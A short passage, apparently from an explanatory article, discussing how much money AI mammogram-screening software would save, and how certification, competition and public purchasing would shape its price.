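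Both arguments can be right because the importance of a saving depends on what it is compared with. Saving $5.5 million makes no visible difference to a county health department's budget, but it could pay for a lot of mammograms. A company that only reads scans spends a much larger share of its money on radiologists, so the same software could greatly increase its profits. Seth, who opposes replacing radiologists, accepts that the financial case for it may be strong.

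How much of the saving reaches hospitals or patients depends on the price of the AI. If only one company is certified to sell AI for clearing mammograms, it can charge nearly as much as the radiologists its product replaces, and the programme will save time but little money. Competition between certified products would push the price down towards the cost of running and insuring them. A public programme that buys for a whole country could bargain for a lower price, or pay for a publicly owned algorithm, which many Australian women said they would prefer.
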